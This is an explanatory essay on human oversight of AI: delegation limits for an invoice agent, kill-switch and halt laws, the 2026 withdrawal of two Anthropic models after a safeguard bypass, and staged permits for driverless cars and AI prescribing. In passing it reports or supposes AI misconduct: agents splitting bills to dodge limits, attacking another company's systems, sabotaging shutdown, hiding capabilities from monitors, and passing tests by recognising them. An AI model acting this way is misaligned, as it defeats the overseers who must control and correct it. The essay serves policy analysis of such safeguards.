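The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled goes wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Suppose a manager approves 50 of an AI agent's payments in one batch, and one of them goes to a fraudster. The company and the software vendor can both cite her approval in their defence, although neither gave her enough time to check the payment. This gives them a reason to keep approval steps that do little to prevent harm.

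A written delegation policy can help by recording who chose the limits. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's rules should have to answer for its actions even when she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They also distinguish failures to specify the right rules, to translate them into a form the agent can use, to make the agent comply, and to inspect what it did. Different people may be responsible for each kind of failure.

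This could simply move the blame from whoever approved the payment to whoever signed the policy. To avoid that, the company should hold people responsible to the extent that they could have prevented the harm. The manager should answer for checks she had the time and information to make, the finance director for the limits and staffing, and the vendor for faults in its software.

### A delegation policy for the invoice agent

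Suppose the company draws up a policy after the agent's first three months. The policy keeps payroll and changes to supplier records outside the agent's scope. The bank enforces a daily cap of €15,000 on payments the agent makes without approval, and the agent cannot edit its own limits or logs.

| Type of payment | Before the money leaves | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 to a regular supplier, matching an order | The agent pays, and the bank holds the money overnight | A clerk checks a random 10% |
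| €1,000 to €5,000 to a regular supplier | The manager reviews a daily batch | A second person rechecks a sample each month |
| Over €5,000, or any payment to a new supplier or new bank details | A clerk telephones the supplier on a known number, then the manager decides | A second person rechecks every payment |

The €1,000 limit is based on the agent's 3,000 clean invoices, the company recovering half of any wrong payments, and the assumption that nobody had to correct the agent's proposals.

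Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest combining fixed rules with an AI system that assesses ambiguous cases. For example, a second model could flag a cleaning company's invoice for software even if the amount is within the limit set by the rules. The second model should be able to add a check but not remove one.

On a typical day, 40 of the 50 invoices might fall in the first row, eight in the second and two in the third. If a sampled or batched invoice takes three minutes and an individual decision takes 15, the first checks take:

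$$(4\times3)+(8\times3)+(2\times15)=66\text{ minutes}$$

At the same rates, approving every payment would take 174 minutes. The policy saves almost two hours a day, minus the time spent on second checks, and gives staff more time for each doubtful invoice.

The random sample covers four payments a day, or about 80 a month. If the agent makes errors independently at rate *p*, and the clerk recognises every error in the sample, the chance that the clerk finds at least one in a month is $1-(1-p)^{80}$. The company also needs to avoid lowering the limit after every isolated mistake, so it might lower it only after two errors in a month.

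| Agent's true error rate | Chance of at least one error in the sample | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 6% |
| 1% | 55% | 19% |
| 3% | 91% | 70% |
| 5% | 98% | 91% |

This trigger lowers the agent's limit to €500 until someone finds the cause of the errors. A single error leads to an investigation but no automatic change. If the agent is as accurate as clerks who make one error in 200 invoices, the trigger would lower its limit needlessly about once every 16 months. If the agent's error rate rose to 3%, the trigger would lower the limit within two months about 91% of the time.

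If the agent splits a bill to get round its limit, pays an unconfirmed account or changes to a new model version, the company should immediately go back to requiring approval for every payment, without waiting for a second error. It can do the same when it learns of a new kind of fraud.

Raising the limit should be harder than lowering it. The manager can lower it alone at any time. To raise it, she and the finance director must agree after reviewing at least three months of sampled payments, and they may raise it by only one step. Unless they review and renew the increase after another three months, payments continue under the previous limit.

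The company also has to test the manager's approvals. Each week it plants an incorrect invoice in one of her batches and has the bank block the payment in case she approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends this kind of test, along with tracking how quickly people approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If the manager misses two planted invoices in three months, someone else takes over some of her approvals, so that the agent doesn't gain autonomy because she has become less careful.

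Finally, anyone in the finance department can halt the agent for an hour. The halt revokes its access to the bank, cancels queued retries and suspends its sub-agents. A fraud alarm triggers the same halt automatically. A short delay does the invoice company little harm, so it can suspend payments first and investigate afterwards, whereas OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false before they must pause a run.

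Every three months, the company halts the agent for a day and has its clerks process the invoices by hand. At six minutes each, 50 invoices take five hours. The drill tests the halt and gives the clerks practice. If they can't finish the invoices, the company should return some of the daily work to them before it gives the agent more autonomy.

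## Laws that require or empower a halt

The invoice company decided for itself that anyone in its finance department could halt the agent. A law can take part of that decision away from a company. Some laws require a means of halting. Perez gives the example of an 1893 act of the US Congress that made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes. Other laws let a public authority order a halt. Each kind of law is weak without the other, because a company may never use the means of halting it is required to have, and an official's order works only if someone is able to carry it out.

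### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known requirement is in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Paying suppliers is not a listed use, so the Act probably does not require the invoice company to have an off switch. If the company also used an AI system to rank applicants for jobs in its finance department, that use would be on the list.

The current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also supply it in a form that enables the deployer's overseers to do five things:

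- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Supporters of the stopping view can point out that every intervention on this list restrains the system or sets aside its output, and that nothing on it lets the recruiter give the system more autonomy once it has a good record. Supporters of the delegation view can answer that three of the five items concern understanding, and that the article requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, context of use and "level of autonomy".

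But the article takes the level of autonomy as given. It requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems, and the overseer doesn't choose how autonomous a system should be. In the delegation view, that choice is the most important decision. The article also requires more than the stopping view does, since the recruiter must be able to reject one ranking while the system keeps running.

The stop button requirement is looser than its fame suggests. The deployer's overseers need each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article allows the ability to intervene as an alternative to the ability to interrupt. It also does not define a safe state. For the ranking system, a sensible definition would be that no applicant receives a rejection based on a half-finished ranking, but the provider and the company would have to work that out themselves.

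The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Either person can therefore block action on a match without stopping the system.

### Suspending a system and withdrawing a model

Article 14 makes a halt possible but does not require one. Under Article 26(5), a company deploying a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. The company does not have to prove the danger first. If the recruiter notices that the system keeps ranking women below equally qualified men, the company should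 suspend it even if no one has yet established why.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the one that ranks applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Commission's power over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale, it can also ask for measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

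The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. That suits a flaw that evaluators have documented over several weeks, but it would do little to stop agents that are already breaking into another company's systems.

### What forty instruments leave out

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of the seven apply to systems already in operation, one each from the EU, Korea and Vietnam. The Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

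None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what must be preserved, or when the system may run again. Perez adds that provisions on interruption rarely specify who may stop a system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. In the invoice case, a duty to be able to stop the agent would not specify whether the bank or the software vendor should act first, or whether the company must keep the agent's logs. Under that duty, the company could also halt the agent at nine and restart it at ten without fixing the fault.

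Lawmakers may have good reasons for leaving some of this out. A system that ranks job applicants should be halted differently from one that runs a power grid, and technical standards can handle such differences better than a statute can. But a statute can still specify who decides on a restart and what evidence they need.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government halted two versions of a new Anthropic AI model without a law written for that purpose. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, had classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

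On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

The government argued that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. This mattered because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. But the government disclosed no specific finding about national security, and it did not publish the directive or its legal basis.

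Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The point about other models is the strongest, because withdrawing one model does little for security if an attacker can switch to another. The lack of demonstrated harm is a weaker objection, since a halt is often meant to prevent harm. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the evidence the government withheld.

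The models returned in stages. The government had begun to loosen its restrictions on Mythos by June 26. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, access resumed on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide again on July 1. Perez observes that this restart was conditional on evidence, a requirement that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a special statute, but in this case it lacked a tool suited to the problem. Export controls distinguish people by nationality, yet the bypass would have worked equally well for an American attacker, and most foreign users were doing nothing dangerous. An order aimed at the flaw could have blocked cybersecurity requests until the new classifier was ready.

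If the invoice company had built its agent on Fable 5, it would have lost the agent for 12 working days, even though its suppliers had nothing to do with the bypass. At 50 invoices a day, its clerks would have had to process 600 invoices by hand, which is 60 hours of extra work at six minutes each.

The order was also hard to contest because nobody had stated its legal basis. An executive order from the previous week did not supply one, and it expressly declined to authorise compulsory government clearance of new models. In the same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although the government's leverage came only from voluntary agreements. A law that empowers officials to halt AI could therefore also limit a power they already exercise.

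### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), followed in July. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules making developers keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, presented it as urgent legislation for models that go rogue and escape their guardrails.

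Despite its name, the bill is partly about adjusting AI systems. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving work to a backup or an earlier version. Someone who holds the delegation view could accept most of these responses, although they all reduce autonomy.

The Secretary could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

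- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The last two need not involve damage. If an invoice agent raised its own payment limit without permission, that could count as a loss of control, because the bill's examples include altering "operational rules or safety restrictions". The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, so one edited payment limit should not lead to a nationwide shutdown. Even so, the definition would let officials act in a very large number of cases.

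The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

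These provisions deal with authority and preservation better than most of the instruments Perez surveyed. But the bill has no terms for restarting a model, and an order would have no expiry date.

The AI "kill switch" bill sets a general maximum fine of $2 million a day and a higher maximum of $20 million a day for breaching its provisions on emergency orders. Press accounts of the fines differ. Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026) gives the maximum as $2 million a day in one place and $20 million a day in another, while the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives it as $20 million per violation.

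A developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million from it each day, so the fine alone might cost less than obeying. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene, and that threat would probably deter the company more than the fine.

### Which halts the bill would cover

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, the revenue requirement would exempt many new models, whose failures people understand least. Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025 because Anthropic had not released it. Officials might interpret "technology" to mean a developer's whole line of models, and the Secretary could revise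 the definitions by rule.

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exclusion is justified because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and they would do so less often if each success could bring a shutdown order. But the exclusion should end when a model leaves the test environment. The bill comes close to this by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it sets no such condition for other structured testing.

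The bill probably would not have authorised the June order either. The government was worried about people getting round a model's safeguards, but the bill's triggers concern what a model does against its developer's or operator's intentions. A demonstrated bypass that caused no deaths or large losses does not clearly fit any of the four triggers.

By late November the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a Senate bill and a second House bill with similar aims. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported on November 23 that none of the federal or California proposals it examined had become law.

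### California's two attempts

Two years earlier, in 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Under the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training one of the largest models. The requirement would therefore have applied to unreleased models like the one OpenAI was testing in July 2026, which the federal bill would probably not cover.

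Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, quotes his complaint that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. He thought regulation should consider where and how people use a model. This objection has some force against rules for everyday use, since a large model that summarises recipes poses little danger, but it is weaker against a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because they may not know beforehand which uses will be dangerous.

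The law California did adopt, in force since January 1, 2026, deals mainly with public reporting of models' capabilities, risks and safety incidents, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. It does not settle the question of emergency shutdowns.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Wright (2026), in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, described the order as a step towards considering a kill switch. It did not create one, but Newsom appointed four experts to advise on how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models.

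Their advice informed a set of recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

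All of this needs legislation, which legislators can introduce from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". A federal law could limit what California may do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

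### The British refusal

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government took the opposite position in September and rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline's objection was that superintelligent systems built in the United States would steamroll the country anyway.

The British government could disconnect a dangerous AI system from the country's hospitals or power stations, even if it could not shut down the data centre in Texas where the system runs. A national power to halt AI would therefore be useful but incomplete, so there is reason to seek international agreement as well. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must remain in control of AI.

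The provisions and proposals differ mainly in who acts and what allows them to.

| Measure | Who acts | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider builds in a means to intervene or stop | Before it supplies a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer suspends its use | When it has reason to think there is a risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
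| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission asks a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds this necessary and appropriate | Has applied since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security orders proportionate action | After determining that a covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | State officials order a shutdown | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Awaiting legislation |

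### The case for a public power to halt

A developer has an interest in keeping its model running and may also be the main judge of whether the model is dangerous. A public authority can act for people who have no contract with the developer and no access to its controls. If Hugging Face had known that OpenAI's agents were attacking it and OpenAI had refused to stop them, Hugging Face would have needed a court or an official to compel OpenAI to do so. Perez's incident data suggest that legal authority is often missing, although less often for AI agents than for other systems.

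Supporters also value speed. A lawsuit may take years, whereas the Commerce Department's directive took effect within hours. But officials can't act on an incident until they know about it, and under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could legally wait two weeks after discovering one before informing the Secretary. California's proposed 48-hour limit suits an emergency power much better.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The federal bill names an official and lists the triggers. It is least clear about when a halt is justified, because its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe both an agent that attacks a power station and one that tidies the wrong folder.

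### Misuse, collateral harm and false assurance

A government could use the power to order a halt to punish a company, control information or gain an advantage over another country, as Huxiu warns. The federal bill has some safeguards, but the officials the Secretary must consult also serve the president, and a court would review an order only after it had taken effect. An independent decision-maker or an automatic expiry date would protect developers better. California's condition that the company must first have refused to act would also limit misuse, though it could cause delays when a company is slow to answer.

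A halt may also harm people who depend on the model. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but that test doesn't expressly require the Secretary to consider the hospitals or payment systems that would stop working. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to weigh the harm a halt would cause and to use the mildest measure that would end the danger.

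An order to halt would not stop every system, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. Huxiu argues that limits set in advance, such as a cap on each payment or a delay before a deletion takes effect, are more practical than a central switch because nobody has to decide whether the AI is out of control. This argument supports the delegation view, but only for harms that someone foresaw.

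Perez would require a wider range of people to be able to stop an AI system. He proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, an emergency power to order infrastructure operators to interrupt agents, and a right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. The federal bill directs its orders to the developer or operator, so it would cover a cloud provider only if the provider itself met the bill's definition. Perez's approach would give officials another option when a developer cannot stop its own agents. It would also let them interrupt more services unrelated to the incident, which makes safeguards against misuse more important.

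A legal requirement can also reassure people without making them safer. Bureau of AI argues that an emergency power is of little use if nobody has defined its triggers or tested the shutdown. California's plan to make developers demonstrate a shutdown addresses the lack of testing. Under the federal bill, officials would verify that a company had carried out an order, but the bill does not require a drill before the first emergency.

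Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He studied 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, for example by reviewing or overriding their recommendations. He found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies could therefore make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors to the person checking it.

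Green's criticism applies directly to Article 14. A recruiter who knows that people rely too much on automated rankings may still rely on them too much herself, and if a rejected applicant complains, the company may point to her power to override the system. The criticism applies less directly to emergency shutdowns, which require less knowledge, although a regulator usually knows less about a system than the people who run it.

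Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

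## Permission that regulators grant in stages

An agency often can't get the evidence that Green asks for until a system has operated somewhere. Some regulators therefore grant permission in stages. They first let a company operate its system in a limited way and report the results, then allow wider operation if the results are good enough. They also keep the power to withdraw permission.

Staged permission applies the delegation view to regulation. The invoice company's delegation policy has the same parts, but its finance manager is risking her own company's money, while a regulator has to decide for pedestrians and patients, many of whom never agreed to take part. Unlike regulators that grant permission in stages, the European Commission doesn't approve a general-purpose model before release, though it can restrict one.

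### California's permits for driverless cars

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs a series of permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which revised its rules in April 2026. The company must test its cars with a driver and then without one before it may offer them to the public. The table gives the main requirements for ordinary cars, taken from the regulations and from California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

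| Permit | What the company needs first | What it may do | How long the permit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case and trained drivers | Test on public roads with a driver ready to take over, without charging passengers | Two years |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and a safety case | Test with nobody in the driver's seat, without charging passengers | Two years |
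| Deployment | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case and a year's records of collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars | Operate outside a testing programme | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover, among other things, the vehicle's AI, its cybersecurity and how the company operates it. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the safety case.

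The safety case matters because 50,000 miles is very little evidence about rare crashes. A car that drove that far without a serious crash could still average one every 17,000 miles or so, while Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each testing stage, which is still far too few to show how often rare crashes happen.

A deployment permit covers only the conditions it describes. The company needs further approval before its cars can enter a new area, use a different type of road, run at different hours or drive in weather the permit excluded. For each change, the company must submit an updated safety case and test for another 25,000 miles.

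### How the scheme relies on halts

At the first stage, the driver can take over. When the driver's seat is empty at later stages, the car must be able to come to a controlled stop if its driving system fails, and move out of traffic if practicable. The company must monitor the car remotely. Since July 2026 it has had to certify that its staff can immobilise the car and can answer emergency services within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

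The DMV can restrict a company's whole fleet by reducing the number of cars, the area they operate in or their hours, or by requiring the company to put a person back in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can suspend one immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company can ask for a hearing, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime. The DMV lifts the suspension once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

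These rules include much of what supporters of each view want. They also set a condition for restarting, which Perez found almost entirely missing from AI laws. But they show that staged permission depends on the power to halt more than the reverse. A regulator could have an emergency power to stop driverless cars without granting permission in stages, whereas letting the cars onto the road for a trial would be reckless if nobody could end the trial.

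### Pony.ai and Cruise

In November 2021 the DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after one of the company's cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. The crash injured no one, and Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers. In May 2022 the DMV revoked that permission too, because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' driving records. Testing in this first stage relies on safety drivers to catch the car's mistakes, so the regulator needs evidence about the drivers as well as the car.

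The suspension of Cruise in 2023 was more serious, because the company already had a deployment permit. On the evening of October 2, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

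A driverless car normally reaches a safe state by pulling over. Here the car would have done less harm by staying where it was, but it followed the usual procedure. Under the current rules, companies are still supposed to move a failing car away from traffic where practicable, and a car can determine whether that is practicable only if it detects what is underneath it.

The next day, Cruise met the DMV and showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing the danger and the company's failure to disclose it. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver. Cruise therefore went back to the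 first stage, but it had kept its driverless permits for 22 days after the accident.

Granting permission in stages achieves less if another regulator lets companies skip the stages. The California Public Utilities Commission shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV, and San Francisco had asked the commission to expand their operation incrementally and to require evidence of safety first. *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) repeats the city's call for the commission to reverse what the city described as an unlimited expansion.

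### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged permission in a harder setting than driving. A car crash is obvious at once, but a patient who gets the wrong medicine may not fall ill for weeks. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law do not technically allow this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

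The patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew any of 192 listed medicines, including antidepressants and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

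Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

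The second phase is the larger step for patients, because a wrong renewal can reach someone before a doctor sees it. Pharmacists are a partial check, since the system must label its renewals as AI-generated and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a doctor. By the third phase, the monthly review covers at most one in ten renewals, so a rare error could continue for some time.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, which gives the state a record of what the AI proposed before anyone corrected it. But the agreement sets no minimum score for the AI. Officials have said Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the second phase, so the decision depends on their judgement.

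The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The state can end it at any time for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its exemption from the ordinary rules. Withdrawing permission is therefore simpler than in California, where the DMV needs grounds to suspend a permit.

### What happened in Utah

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The officials invited the board to help examine the results.

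This is a good argument for continuing the first phase, but it does little to show whether the second should follow. The board was worried about an AI that would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight, and the plan leads to such a system. A supporter of the stopping view might also object that the board, whose members know most about prescribing, could only advise.

The early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In the analyses, cases where doctors disagreed with the AI posed a minor to moderate risk to the patient at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less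 likely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. Those records could reveal a diagnosis that a patient had forgotten to mention.

In October the state added three pilots. One covers first prescriptions for acne, which Doctronic's agreement does not allow, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually provide care without human review. So Utah is expanding what AI may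 do both by moving a pilot through its phases and by approving new kinds of task. Evidence from renewals is of little help in judging new kinds of task, because choosing a treatment takes different skills from continuing one.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, described the office's expertise as working out which lines in medicine to redraw and "how we tell when they move". This is close to what oversight means on the delegation view.

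### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore leaves the staging to companies. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority first published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them as they work.

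The invoice company could follow this advice without asking anyone for permission. That suits the many uses of agents that a regulator would never have time to examine. But nobody outside the company would check its evidence before it raised the agent's limit, and the framework itself doesn't give any official the power to make the company lower it again.

### Pacing frontier development

Frontier AI companies have no permit system like California's, but some of their leaders have proposed something similar. Perez recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for evaluators inside AI companies and for coordinated checkpoints based on models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators.

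In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. Companies would have to carry out risk assessments and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

The wait could be either a slow halt or a stage, depending on what happens when it ends. If the company may continue on day 90 whatever the tests have found, the rule only delays it. If evaluators must be satisfied first, the rule works like a California permit. Under a middle option, the company may continue unless the government shows that the next step is too dangerous. A fixed wait combined with a power to block training seems closest to this, and would put the burden of proof on officials who have had at most three months to study the model.

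Three months is fast for a regulator. California's DMV allows itself 30 business days just to tell a company whether its application is complete. Sixty days would also leave little time for problems that come to light slowly. In the Hugging Face incident, about eight weeks passed between the first sign of trouble at OpenAI and the company's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Evaluators inside the company might have worked faster, but only if staff had shown them what each team knew.

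### Pacing compared with a pause

Amodei opposes a general pause. The best-known proposal for one is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

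The 2025 statement is stricter than the 2023 letter, but it is closer to staged permission because it specifies what evidence would lift the ban, while the letter gave a minimum period. Pausing and pacing are therefore not complete opposites, since a pause with a condition for ending it is a form of staged permission with a very demanding requirement for the next stage.

The choice between stopping and pacing depends largely on whether anyone can tell how dangerous a new model is. If models behave well because they recognise tests, a company could pass every checkpoint and still build something dangerous. Someone who believes this should prefer to stop until the tests improve. Someone who favours pacing can reply that researchers need stronger models to discover what their tests miss, and that a pause by some developers would let others catch up. The argument about research is weaker for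 the most dangerous models, since a failure during the research could itself be the disaster. Pacing also gives competitors time to catch up, but a 90-day delay gives them less than a pause would.

### The charge of regulatory capture

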